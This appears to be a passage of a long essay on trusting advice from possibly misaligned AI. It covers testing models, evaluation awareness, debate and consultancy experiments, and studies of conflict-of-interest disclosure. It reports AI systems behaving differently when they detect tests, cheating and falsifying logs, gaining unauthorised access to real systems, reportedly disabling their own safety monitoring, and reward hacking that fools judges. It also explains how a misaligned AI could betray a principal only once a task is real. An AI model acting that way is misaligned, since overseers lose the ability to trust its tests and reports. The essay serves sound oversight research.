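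A misaligned AI gets R if it does the task the bad way, −1 if it does it the good way, and 0 if the principal doesn't use it. If it can tell tests from the real task, it will pass every test and then betray the principal on the real task, so passing doesn't change α. At α = 0.8, the principal should not use the AI.

Chen and colleagues therefore let the principal hide which task is real. The principal runs the AI on N simulated tasks, resetting its memory each time, and uses it for the real task only if it behaved well in all N. The AI knows the procedure but not which stage it has reached, so it can't behave well in the tests alone. It has to choose one probability p of behaving well and apply it everywhere. Its expected payoff is

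pᴺ × [(1 − p)R − p],

where the first part is its chance of passing every test. If p is 1, the AI always passes but then does the real task the good way, which it dislikes. If p is 0, it fails the first test and never gets to act. The best choice for it is

p = N/(N+1) × R/(R+1).

If R is 4 and there are 20 tests, a misaligned AI behaves well 76% of the time on each task and passes all 20 tests only 0.4% of the time. Passing all 20 therefore raises α from 0.8 to 0.999. A single test would raise it to 0.91, which is just enough. With 20 tests the principal's expected payoff is almost 8, compared with zero if the AI recognises the tests. Tests that exposed every misaligned AI would give the maximum payoff of 8, because the AI is aligned 80% of the time and is then worth 10.

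Chen and colleagues call this the screening effect, and prove that it becomes perfect as the number of tests grows. Tests can also have a disciplining effect, in which a misaligned AI behaves well on the real task because that task might be a test. This matters when the AI has a lot to gain from being used. If R is 99, it is willing to behave well up to 99% of the time for the chance to misbehave the other 1%. The principal can promise to use any AI that behaves well in just under 99% of a very long series of tests. A misaligned AI will then behave well about 99% of the time on the real task too, so the average value of using it is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 90 = 9. The principal averages 9.8 overall, compared with 8 from identifying and rejecting every misaligned AI.

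Unlike the doctor with her trust region, this principal has to be able to keep a promise. If they would gladly use an AI they knew was misaligned, they have no reason to insist on good test results, and the AI then has no reason to behave well. Chen and colleagues show that without a binding promise, the principal can get at most the payoff from perfect screening, which is 8 in this example.

### What gives a test away

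These results depend on the AI being unable to tell a test from the real task. Chen and colleagues prove that screening still works if the AI sees partial clues, as long as every clue that might accompany the real task also appears regularly in tests. Suppose a clue always accompanies the real task and appears in 1% of tests. With 20 tests and R equal to 4, the AI's best strategy is to behave well until it sees the clue and then betray the principal. It passes all 20 tests 82% of the time, so α rises only to 0.83, the same as after 20 sound answers from an oracle that might betray one time in a hundred. With 1,000 tests, α reaches about 0.99, but no number of tests helps if the clue never appears in them.

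An AI that remembers its earlier tasks is harder to test. The principal can draw the number of tests at random so that the AI can't tell whether a task is real. In theory this also works, but only if the principal has committed to use the AI after whatever number of tests is drawn, which will sometimes be zero. Without that commitment, the tests don't help. At the last stage the procedure allows, the AI knows that the task is real, so a misaligned AI betrays the principal. The principal knows this and will use the AI at that stage only if they were already willing to use it before the tests. The same reasoning applies to each earlier stage in turn, so the principal gets only the payoff from the simplest rule, which is zero at α = 0.8.

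The principal must also be able to recognise a bad answer in a test. Chen and colleagues assume that the results become visible once the AI acts. This is reasonable for computer code but much less reasonable for strategy, because nobody can run a simulated war and trust the outcome. A principal could ask about past wars whose outcomes are known, but a well-read oracle would recognise them and know that nothing depended on its answer.

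Developers already try to build tests that resemble real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes one method, in which the new model continues anonymised conversations with an earlier model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that the new model can still recognise this as a test. When the task involves tools such as a code repository, another model has to invent the tools' responses, and inconsistencies in them can reveal that the situation is artificial. OpenAI also notes that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify.

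### Whether current models notice

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracks it through part of the training of OpenAI's model o3, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of training included no alignment tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same behaviour in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

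More recent models voice such suspicions far more often. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. In Chen and colleagues' model, only tests that the AI might take for real count. On these figures, at most 16% to 43% of the tests would count, depending on the AI, and fewer if the models sometimes notice a test without writing it down.

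Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models they studied did worse in tests than in real cases, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae. Models that correctly guessed that the test measured whether they respected warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions succeeded 22.8% of the time. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only approximately, but their result means that a principal can't correct a test score by assuming that it is too high.

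For at least one newer model, the score does seem to overstate how well it behaves outside tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut cheating from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, and from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The post describes the work as very tentative and the product of a couple of days. If the rates are right, Fable 5.2 would give 20 honest results in a row about 23% of the time with the line, and about once in 4,000 attempts without it. The same clean record could therefore be weak or very strong evidence of honesty, depending on whether the instructions included that line.

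Anthropic has looked for cases where models are aware of being tested but don't say so. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that investigators used tools for reading a model's internal states on transcripts from an automated audit. They linked awareness of being tested to an actual choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, and in 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for saying little about which way the awareness pushed those choices, or how far.

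### What a clean result leaves open

When training gives a model a clean record, test results alone can't show why. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, a model records values above a permitted limit and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. Between late training and release, the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and the share of cases in which the model wrote about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing such thoughts down, and OpenAI is still working on telling the two apart. OpenAI's earlier post *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares a scheming model to a stock trader who breaks the law and covers his tracks so well that, from outside, he looks as lawful as an honest trader and more effective.

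A clean record also depends on how hard someone has looked. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out some that should have been included, and these contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The larger scan is much better evidence than the first search, but Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by its first stage, and a principal with doubts about Claude would have to give that review less weight.

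In these incidents, the tests' operators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Uncertainty about whether a task is real therefore doesn't always make an AI safer. It restrains a misaligned AI that wants to affect the real world and fears exposure, but it may encourage an AI that breaks rules only because it believes nothing real is at stake.

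### From a risk rating to α

Developers summarise this kind of evidence in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, kept the rating at "low". In November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that the risk was still low for Mythos 5.2, but wrote that such assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes" once the data are in.

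The risk of catastrophe can be low even when α isn't high, because the rating also covers how much harm a misaligned model could do before someone stopped it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), on which the September ratings rest, makes separate claims about misalignment and about the harm it could do. It calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected "very unlikely", says that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and considers it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned one has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk is one in a thousand, which many people would call low, but α is 0.9, so the doctor could guarantee herself only 56% of the model's value.

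Alignment and safety can even move in opposite directions. *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on an earlier system card, repeats Anthropic's point that a model can be the best aligned so far and also the one whose alignment failures are most dangerous. The rating also leaves out much that would matter to a principal. An oracle that nudged a government towards a slightly worse trade deal would not cause a catastrophe, but it would still be misaligned in the sense that α measures.

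Test results can also stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had reportedly shown more deception in internal tests than earlier models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. By 21 November the company had published a system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A principal who had come to trust one version would then be taking advice from another. OpenAI says that evidence that established confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next.

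The cancellation is evidence that a model can fail OpenAI's tests, so a pass should be some evidence of alignment. To work out how much a pass should raise α, the principal would need to know what share of misaligned models the tests catch. If they catch half of them and pass every aligned model, a pass raises α from 0.8 to 0.89. If they catch a tenth, it raises α to about 0.82. Estimating that share requires models already known to be misaligned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* draws on the company's experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, but concludes only that undetected misalignment of this kind is "somewhat unlikely". A model deliberately made misaligned may be easier to catch than one that became misaligned without anyone noticing.

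## Chess players and judges advised by possible liars

Nobody knows α for a real oracle, but an experimenter can fix it by assigning honest and lying advisers at random. The people advised then know the odds, and the experimenter can measure whether they do better with an adviser than alone. The closest experiments use chess games and question-answering tests. In most, the adviser is only somewhat stronger than the person advised, or has read something that the person hasn't.

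### The chess-oracle proposal

Miller and colleagues propose a setup with four AI chess players. One takes advice, and another plays against it. The other two are oracles, one trained to help the advised player win and the other to make it lose. The advised player gets one oracle at random and keeps it for the whole game. It knows the odds of getting each kind, but not which kind it has. The players would learn from millions of games, as DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Humans could take the advised player's place later.

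The advised player and its opponent would be equally strong without advice, so any extra wins would come from the oracle. Suppose that obeying a friendly oracle always wins and obeying a hostile one always loses. A player that wins half its games alone should then obey blindly only if α, the probability that the oracle is friendly, is above 0.5. Miller and colleagues want α low enough that blind obedience doesn't help, so that the player gains only if it can tell good advice from bad. To show whether the player is listening, they would have it choose a move before hearing the oracle, then either keep that move or switch to one the oracle proposed.

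An important result would be the value of α below which the player does best to ignore the oracle. Miller and colleagues would count a threshold of 40% as worse news than one of 20%. With the figures above, the difference between that threshold and 50% measures how far the player's own judgement can make up for distrust. If the player should ignore the oracle in every case, the outlook for using more powerful oracles is poor. If it does best by following only the moves it can understand, using more powerful oracles safely may depend on comprehensible advice. The experimenters could also vary the length of the messages, the skill gap and whether the player may ask questions.

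In chess, a hostile oracle that recommends strong moves to gain the player's trust may leave the player in a position good enough to win without further help. A friendly oracle has to find moves that are strong and also look strong to a human, because the best move can look strange.

Six years later, nobody seems to have published a run of this experiment.

### Two games with human liars

People have tried a smaller version of this problem with human advisers. In November 2023 Zane, a member of the online forum LessWrong, began organising games in which a weak player takes advice from three stronger ones, two of whom secretly want the player to lose. *Deception Chess* is Zane's report on the first game. Over about two and a half hours, the player, Alex, faced a chess computer and argued about each move with the advisers in a group chat. Zane was the honest adviser, and each adviser learned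 their role in private.

Alex won, but he put 70% on one of the liars being the honest adviser. That left at most 30% for Zane, who was the honest one, which is less than the one-in-three chance Alex could have given each adviser before anyone spoke.

Both liars began by suggesting sound moves. One of them, who posts as aphyer, planned to build trust by being almost entirely honest, then betray Alex late in the game. But the computer played so badly that the game ended before aphyer could do real damage. aphyer thought another 15 moves would probably have been enough. The other liar, Adam, was bolder. At move 17 he suggested a pawn advance that became Alex's first big mistake.

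Because both advisers made mistakes, the honest adviser's advice was not always better than the liar's. At move 21 Zane recommended an aggressive queen move. aphyer privately agreed that it was best, but talked Alex out of it by making up a risk that the queen would be trapped. A chess engine later showed that the risk was real, so the liar had saved Alex from the honest adviser's mistake. At move 30 Zane proposed giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning position, and Alex refused because it looked like a trap. He missed a good move, but it did not lose him the game.

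Alex judged the moves and spent little effort judging the advisers. He asked whether each suggestion would leave him better off than the alternatives, and he avoided risky positions even when the advisers strongly recommended them. He also took it as a strong sign when all three agreed. This was sound because he knew one adviser was honest, so a unanimous recommendation could be a mistake but not purely a trick. He thought every move he played had come from at least one adviser, and that many were moves he would not have considered alone.

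The skill gap was small for a test of superhuman advice. Zane estimated very roughly that the group's ratings ranged from 800–900 to 1500–1600 on the American scale, and could not find an opponent that would always beat Alex and always lose to the advisers. The computer opponent was probably rated 1200 to 1300. If Alex had the lowest rating, then by the standard formula he would be expected to score about one point in eleven games against it without help. He would then have had little to lose by listening to the advisers, like the chess player in a nearly hopeless position.

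The gap in skill between player and advisers was wider in the second game. The player was new to chess, and the advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. He lost, although he judged his advisers more accurately than Alex, who had won. He misunderstood chess notation and at least once played a different move from the one the advisers had suggested. At move 22, short of time, he followed a liar's suggestion to capture a rook, though the honest adviser insisted that it was a horrible blunder, and he lost his queen. Afterwards he said he was sure that the adviser who had suggested the capture was lying. He had not realised that there were two liars, but once Zane told him, he picked out the other with 90% confidence.

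Forum members disagreed about what the second game had tested. Zane called the short time limit and the trouble with notation confounders. One reader replied that they were part of the problem under study, because a person advised by AI will also be confused and pressed for time, and a good adviser should foresee and prevent such errors. Another objected that a beginner who keeps getting the notation wrong would lose even if every adviser were honest. Zane accepted that the time limit was part of the design but did not accept that the confusion over notation was a fair model of the real case.

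Someone could have settled that dispute by having the same player play with three honest advisers and with none, but nobody did, and Zane never organised a third game. Zane also noted a difficulty that exists either way. The advisers in the second game could hardly discuss anything beyond the next move or two with a beginner, so they had to argue from general principles, and the honest adviser then found it harder to justify his suggestions against the liars'.

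### One expert who may be lying

Larger experiments come from research on how weak judges could supervise strong AI systems. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a condition called consultancy, in which a judge has to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters. The judge can't read the story. A consultant who has read it argues for the right answer half the time and for the wrong one the other half. The judge may question the consultant for as many rounds as they like, with a small penalty per round, and then gives a probability for each answer. The consultant can show the judge short passages that the software marks as genuine quotations.

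The consultants and judges were 19 people at New York University, most of them student debaters. After consultancy, the judges chose the right answer 74% of the time. When the consultant was lying, the judges chose the wrong answer 40% of the time.

A consultant who lies half the time jams the signal in Dworczak and Smolin's sense, so the recommendation alone gives the judges no information. Their gain over guessing therefore came from the arguments and the genuine quotations. Even when the consultant was lying, judges were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

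The judges' confidence was a worse guide than their answers. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus a penalty for extra rounds. Saying "50%" at the start scores −1, and a judge who was right 74% of the time and always said "74%" would average about −0.83 before the penalty. After consultancy the judges averaged −1.24, and the penalty accounts for at most 0.2 of that. They were too confident in too many wrong answers. Someone who bets more when they feel more certain would have gained nothing from these consultants, even though the consultants usually led judges to the right answer.

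When the same study used GPT-4 as a consultant, the judges were right 80% of the time. They did better when it was lying (87%) than when it was honest (74%), because it lied badly.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues used the same kind of story questions to study what happens as the liar becomes more persuasive. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 78% with a language model as consultant. To make the consultants more persuasive, the researchers had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model, which had not read the story, found most convincing. As the consultants became more persuasive, an AI judge's accuracy fell. Arguments for wrong answers benefited more from the extra persuasiveness than arguments for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that training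 had already made the models good at defending the truth and poor at defending falsehoods, so the liars had more room to improve.

### Two experts on opposite sides

Both studies compare consultancy with debate, in which two equally informed experts argue for opposite answers before the judge. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Two later studies tried both methods on questions where people already had opinions or knew little. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the questions covered ten little-known scientific and technical developments, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic.

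The table shows how often judges chose the right answer before and after hearing the experts. For Michael and colleagues' judges, the "before" figure is the rate they would get by guessing.

| Judges and experts | One expert, right half the time | Two opposed experts |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: humans judging humans | 50% → 74% | 50% → 84% |
| Michael and colleagues: humans judging GPT-4 | 50% → 80% | 50% → 78% |
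| Khan and colleagues: humans judging GPT-4 Turbo | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Khan and colleagues: AI judging GPT-4 Turbo | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues: humans judging GPT-4o | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues: humans judging Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |
| Carro and colleagues: Claude Sonnet 4 judging Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% → 77% | 85% → 79% |

A lone expert helped the judge a lot when the expert could quote from a story the judge couldn't see, but didn't help on questions about COVID-19 and science, where no text was hidden from the judge.

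Rahman and colleagues' counts imply that a consultant who was right raised the judges' accuracy from 62% to 84%, and one who was wrong lowered it from 61% to 37%. The consultants cited sources in both cases, and the judges moved about as far towards a falsehood as towards the truth. With these figures, the simplest rule gives a threshold for α of 23.5/(22 + 23.5), or about 0.52, close to the ½ in Dworczak and Smolin's model for two possible answers.

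The gains from debate also shrink in the later studies. Carro and colleagues' human judges improved from 41% to only 58%, when guessing would have given 50%. The people who heard one expert finished at 49%. With roughly 80 to 90 people in each group, the gap between the final scores could easily be chance. Combining judges helped more. When groups voted and each vote was weighted by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it.

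Someone who has heard a debate can also choose to act only when they feel sure. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. Applying the same cut-off in Carro and colleagues' study raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. Confidence after a debate is therefore a useful guide to how far to discount a conclusion, but it is much less useful when the debaters have no text to quote.

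AI judges that already knew most of the answers did not reliably become more accurate after listening to experts. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after hearing either one expert or two, although only the drop after one expert was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after a debate. An earlier study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), had weak language models judge stronger ones on a wide range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, judges did not consistently do better with debate than on their own, unless the experts had information that the judge lacked.

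### What a critic needs

In most of these experiments, the researchers assign one of the two experts to argue for the truth. A principal who questions two copies of the same oracle has no guarantee that either copy will do so. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) drops that assumption. An AI adviser writes its own answer to a coding problem or a logic puzzle and argues for it, and a critic can agree or disagree. A weaker AI then judges whether the answer is correct.

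Elasky and colleagues found that adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs of models they tested. In those three, the judge's score rose by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of treating them as testimony. In the other two pairs, neither was true, and the judge checked the answer much less often once it had a critic to read. Because they tested only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues call it a hypothesis that both conditions are needed, but the results suggest that a second adviser can make a principal less careful.

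An opposing critic can also help while an AI is in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. The judge accepted more and more of its solutions while fewer of them were correct, though nobody had told the model to deceive. When the researchers also trained a critic to argue against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers.

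This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing longer arguments, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues conclude that fooling the judge is probably the default result of such training. An adviser rewarded for answers people find convincing may therefore become misleading even if its developers want it to be honest.

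### Deferring without checking

In consultancy the judge knows that the expert is lying half the time, whereas most people who use an AI know that it is usually right and so are tempted to accept whatever it says. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) seemed to show that people can do better than that. On difficult questions, people who could talk to an unreliable language model outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. The instructions encouraged participants to question the model closely and suggested resetting it from time to time, because it tended to stick to its earlier mistakes.

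Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts. On a test of factual knowledge, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered incorrectly, an average of 4.5 compared with 5.6. Participants who asked it nothing were the most accurate, and those who reset it at least once did worse. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

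An invented example shows how this strategy could produce the original result. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a person knows 40% of them and guesses the rest. They would be right 70% of the time. If the model is also right 70% of the time, a person who answers what they know and copies the model otherwise will be right on 40% + 0.6 × 70%, or 82%. That is better than either the person or the model alone, even though the person hasn't spotted any of the model's mistakes. A hostile model could lie about just the questions the person doesn't know, and the person's accuracy would fall to 40%. If the questions are so hard that the person knows none of the answers, the strategy means copying the model every time.

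The reanalysis is only suggestive, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. Recchia and colleagues did not find the same pattern on questions about long stories, where participants had too little time to read the text and so rarely knew the answer themselves.

They then ran their own experiment, in which 106 people answered questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing it was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help check its answer. People with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so despite their research, participants did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

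Doing the research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Many treated finding nothing that contradicted an answer as support for it. One participant who had struggled with a legal question explained that "more often than not, AI is correct." The list of research questions didn't help much because fewer than half of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. GPT-4 had written the list as well as the wrong answers, and a hostile adviser could deliberately write a far more misleading list.

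Consultancy with an adviser who has a 50% chance of lying is an easy case in one way, because it puts the judge on guard. Recchia and colleagues argue that a fairer comparison is with an AI that gives its best answer. They knew of no published test with human judges and one of the most advanced models in which any method of supervision had beaten that baseline.

### Which results apply to a superhuman adviser

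The high scores in the story experiments are weak evidence about a superhuman adviser. The student judges and their consultants were about equally intelligent, and Khan and colleagues point out that their experts' only advantage was having read the story. They also expect debate to work only where the experts can support their claims with evidence the judge can verify. Without the software that marked genuine quotations, a debater could have invented a different story. An oracle that proposes a military campaign has no such text to quote.

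The direction of the results is more informative. When skilled humans replaced GPT-4 as the lone expert, the judges' accuracy fell from 80% to 74%. When they replaced it as debaters, accuracy rose from 78% to 84%. Khan and colleagues found the same two trends as they made their models more persuasive. If these trends continue, a lone superhuman adviser would be the worst arrangement, and there would be a stronger case for finding it a genuine opponent. But Carro and colleagues' debaters were far more capable than those earlier models, and their human judges reached only 58%. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which several methods of supervision, including debate, all became less successful as the stronger system's advantage grew.

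Recchia and colleagues' findings about people probably carry over to stronger advisers, since they concern the person taking the advice. A stronger adviser would not make people more willing to doubt it or better at looking for evidence against it.

The consultancy experiments don't test the adviser that the previous section warned about, who tells the truth until a lie would gain the most, because their liars have to lie about whichever question comes up. Only the chess liars could choose when to lie, and there were four of them in two games. Running Miller and colleagues' experiment would give much better evidence. Chess programs are already far better than any human, the experimenter can set α at 0.5 or 0.95, and the game has a clear result. A reader of *Deception Chess* has suggested that language models with access to chess programs could now play every part. Miller and colleagues warn,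 however, that developers who outsmart a chess oracle may wrongly conclude that they could safely handle a general one.

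## How people respond to advisers who steer them

The doctor in Dworczak and Smolin's model applies whatever discount the calculation gives, however convincing the AI sounds. Experiments have measured how much people discount advice in practice. Most of these experiments use human advisers, because an experimenter can give them a reason to mislead by changing how they are paid.

### Coins in a jar

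The best-known experiment is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). A chapter of Cain's doctoral thesis of the same title reports it in detail. The researchers split 147 students into advisers and estimators. For each of six jars of coins, an adviser examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value in writing. An estimator received one of these suggestions, saw the jar from about three feet away for ten seconds, and estimated the value of the coins. Estimators could earn up to $5 for being close to the true value.

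One group of advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and a note under each suggestion disclosed this to the estimator. The other two groups earned more when the estimate was too high. For one of these groups, a note in large bold type disclosed the conflict of interest to the estimator, and for the other there was no note. All advisers could also earn a bonus for privately writing down what they really thought the jar was worth. The jars held $18.16 on average.

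| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
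| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest inflated the advice by another $4. Estimators took an average of $6.02 off the advice when they knew about the conflict and $3.35 when they didn't, but they also took $2.27 off honest advice. Advice given with disclosure was $7.68 higher than honest advice and estimators discounted it by only $3.75 more, so about half the inflation remained in their estimates.

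The increases in the advice and in the estimators' errors were statistically significant. The fall in the estimators' earnings was borderline significant, and the increase in their discount could have been due to chance.

The students also tended to undervalue coins, which makes the result harder to interpret. The average estimate after disclosure was almost exactly right, although individual estimates missed by $6.69, and inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. Cain therefore recalculated the earnings as if each jar were worth what the honest advisers had privately thought. On that basis, estimators earned $2.42 per jar with an honest adviser, $1.89 with a hidden conflict and $1.42 with a disclosed one.

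### Why the warning backfired

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the worse advice. Advisers who expect people to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate, like the biased adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model. Advisers may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. An AI may not feel guilt, but strategic exaggeration requires only that the adviser expects its advice to be discounted.

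The estimators didn't know how much to discount the advice. An adviser who cared only about money would give whichever number pushed the estimate highest, regardless of what was in the jar. That advice would carry no information, and according to the models, the estimator should ignore it. The real advisers didn't go that far. After disclosure they added an average of $7.10 to their private estimates, but some added far more than others, so no single discount would have corrected all of their advice. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah argue more generally in *The Limits of Transparency* that people have no good model of how far a conflict of interest biases advice. Every estimator in the experiment received advice, so the results can't show whether they would have done better by ignoring it.

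### What other experiments found

Cain and colleagues reported further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). FORRT's database of replications lists one direct replication of the paper, from 2019, and records it as successful. In that study, which used house prices, advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure. But like the original, it offered little or no evidence that disclosure changed what listeners did. Pooling the two studies still shows listeners earning less after disclosure. The evidence that advisers exaggerate more after disclosure is therefore stronger than the evidence about how listeners respond.

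Not every study has found that disclosure makes advisers exaggerate more. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither helps nor hurts*, deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure. Advisers didn't expect listeners to react strongly to disclosure, and they didn't think it made deception more acceptable.

Reputation can keep advisers honest, but disclosing their conflicts of interest may undo this. In Deck and Tracy's (2021) *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, 72 people played a game in which clients chose between two advisers by their star ratings, then used the chosen adviser's estimates to choose between two jars of coins. The adviser earned 75 cents for each client and another 50 cents if the client took jar A. When clients didn't know about the extra 50 cents, advisers showed little sign of favouring jar A. When clients did know, advisers overstated jar A's value,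 and clients could not fully allow for this. Clients learned the exact value of the jar they took but only the rough value of the other, so they could rarely be sure that they had chosen badly. A government that follows an oracle's strategy will know even less about how the alternatives would have turned out.

Other researchers have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review three such lines of work, in which listeners received feedback on past advice, could punish bad advisers, or dealt with advisers whose profession puts clients first. They object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to identify. In one, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so advice outside the range had to be a lie. Cain is defending his own results, but the objection matters for superhuman advice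 because a principal could rarely prove that a bad recommendation was deliberate.

Disclosure can also have no effect on experts. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial with 838 reviewers of 1,480 manuscripts at a medical journal, in which only some reviewers saw the authors' declared conflicts of interest. According to Maderer's news report on the trial, *Study* (2019), the declarations did not change the reviewers' recommendations or their ratings of the research.

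### A discount that barely changes

In many experiments on advice, a person makes an estimate, sees someone else's and then revises their own. The weight of advice is the share of the gap between the two estimates that the person closes. Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 140 has given the advice a weight of 40%. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. The average weight was 32% when the description of the adviser suggested low-quality advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

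Under the models, responses should vary far more. In the symmetric triage example, the doctor starts with a 50% chance of illness and the AI reports 98%. Using her trust region, she moves 11% of the way towards the AI's report if α is 0.6, 54% if α is 0.9 and 87% if α is 0.99.

We can estimate how much value she would lose by using the usual weights. Suppose she moves a fixed share of the way from ½ towards every report, and otherwise decides as before. The table shows the share of an honest AI's value that she can guarantee.

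| α | Following the trust region | Moving 32% of the way | Moving 48% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3% | −18% | −41% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 56% | 36% | 44% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 45% | 59% |
| 0.99 | 94% | 52% | 70% |

The comparison is loose, because the people in these experiments were judging how good an adviser was, not whether it might be working against them. But it shows that the same habit can lead people to trust a doubtful AI too much and a reliable one too little. At α = 0.6, moving 48% of the way toward the advice leaves her much worse off than having no AI. At α = 0.99, she gives up about a quarter of what she could have had.

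### Too much distrust of sound advice

The coin-jar experiment measured the second mistake. Estimators with an honest adviser were told in a note that the adviser gained from their accuracy, and the advisers had looked at the jars for longer and from closer up. The estimators still took $2.27 off advice that was already $1.68 too low on average, which moved them further from the truth.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can damage an adviser whose advice is good. Sah and Feiler (2020) call this the disclosure penalty and studied it in six experiments with 1,766 people. Someone who learns only that an AI adviser might be misaligned is in a similar position to someone whose adviser has disclosed a conflict, because aligned and misaligned AIs come with the same warning. None of these experiments used an AI adviser, so they can't show whether people distrust sound advice from a machine more or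 less than sound advice from a person.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

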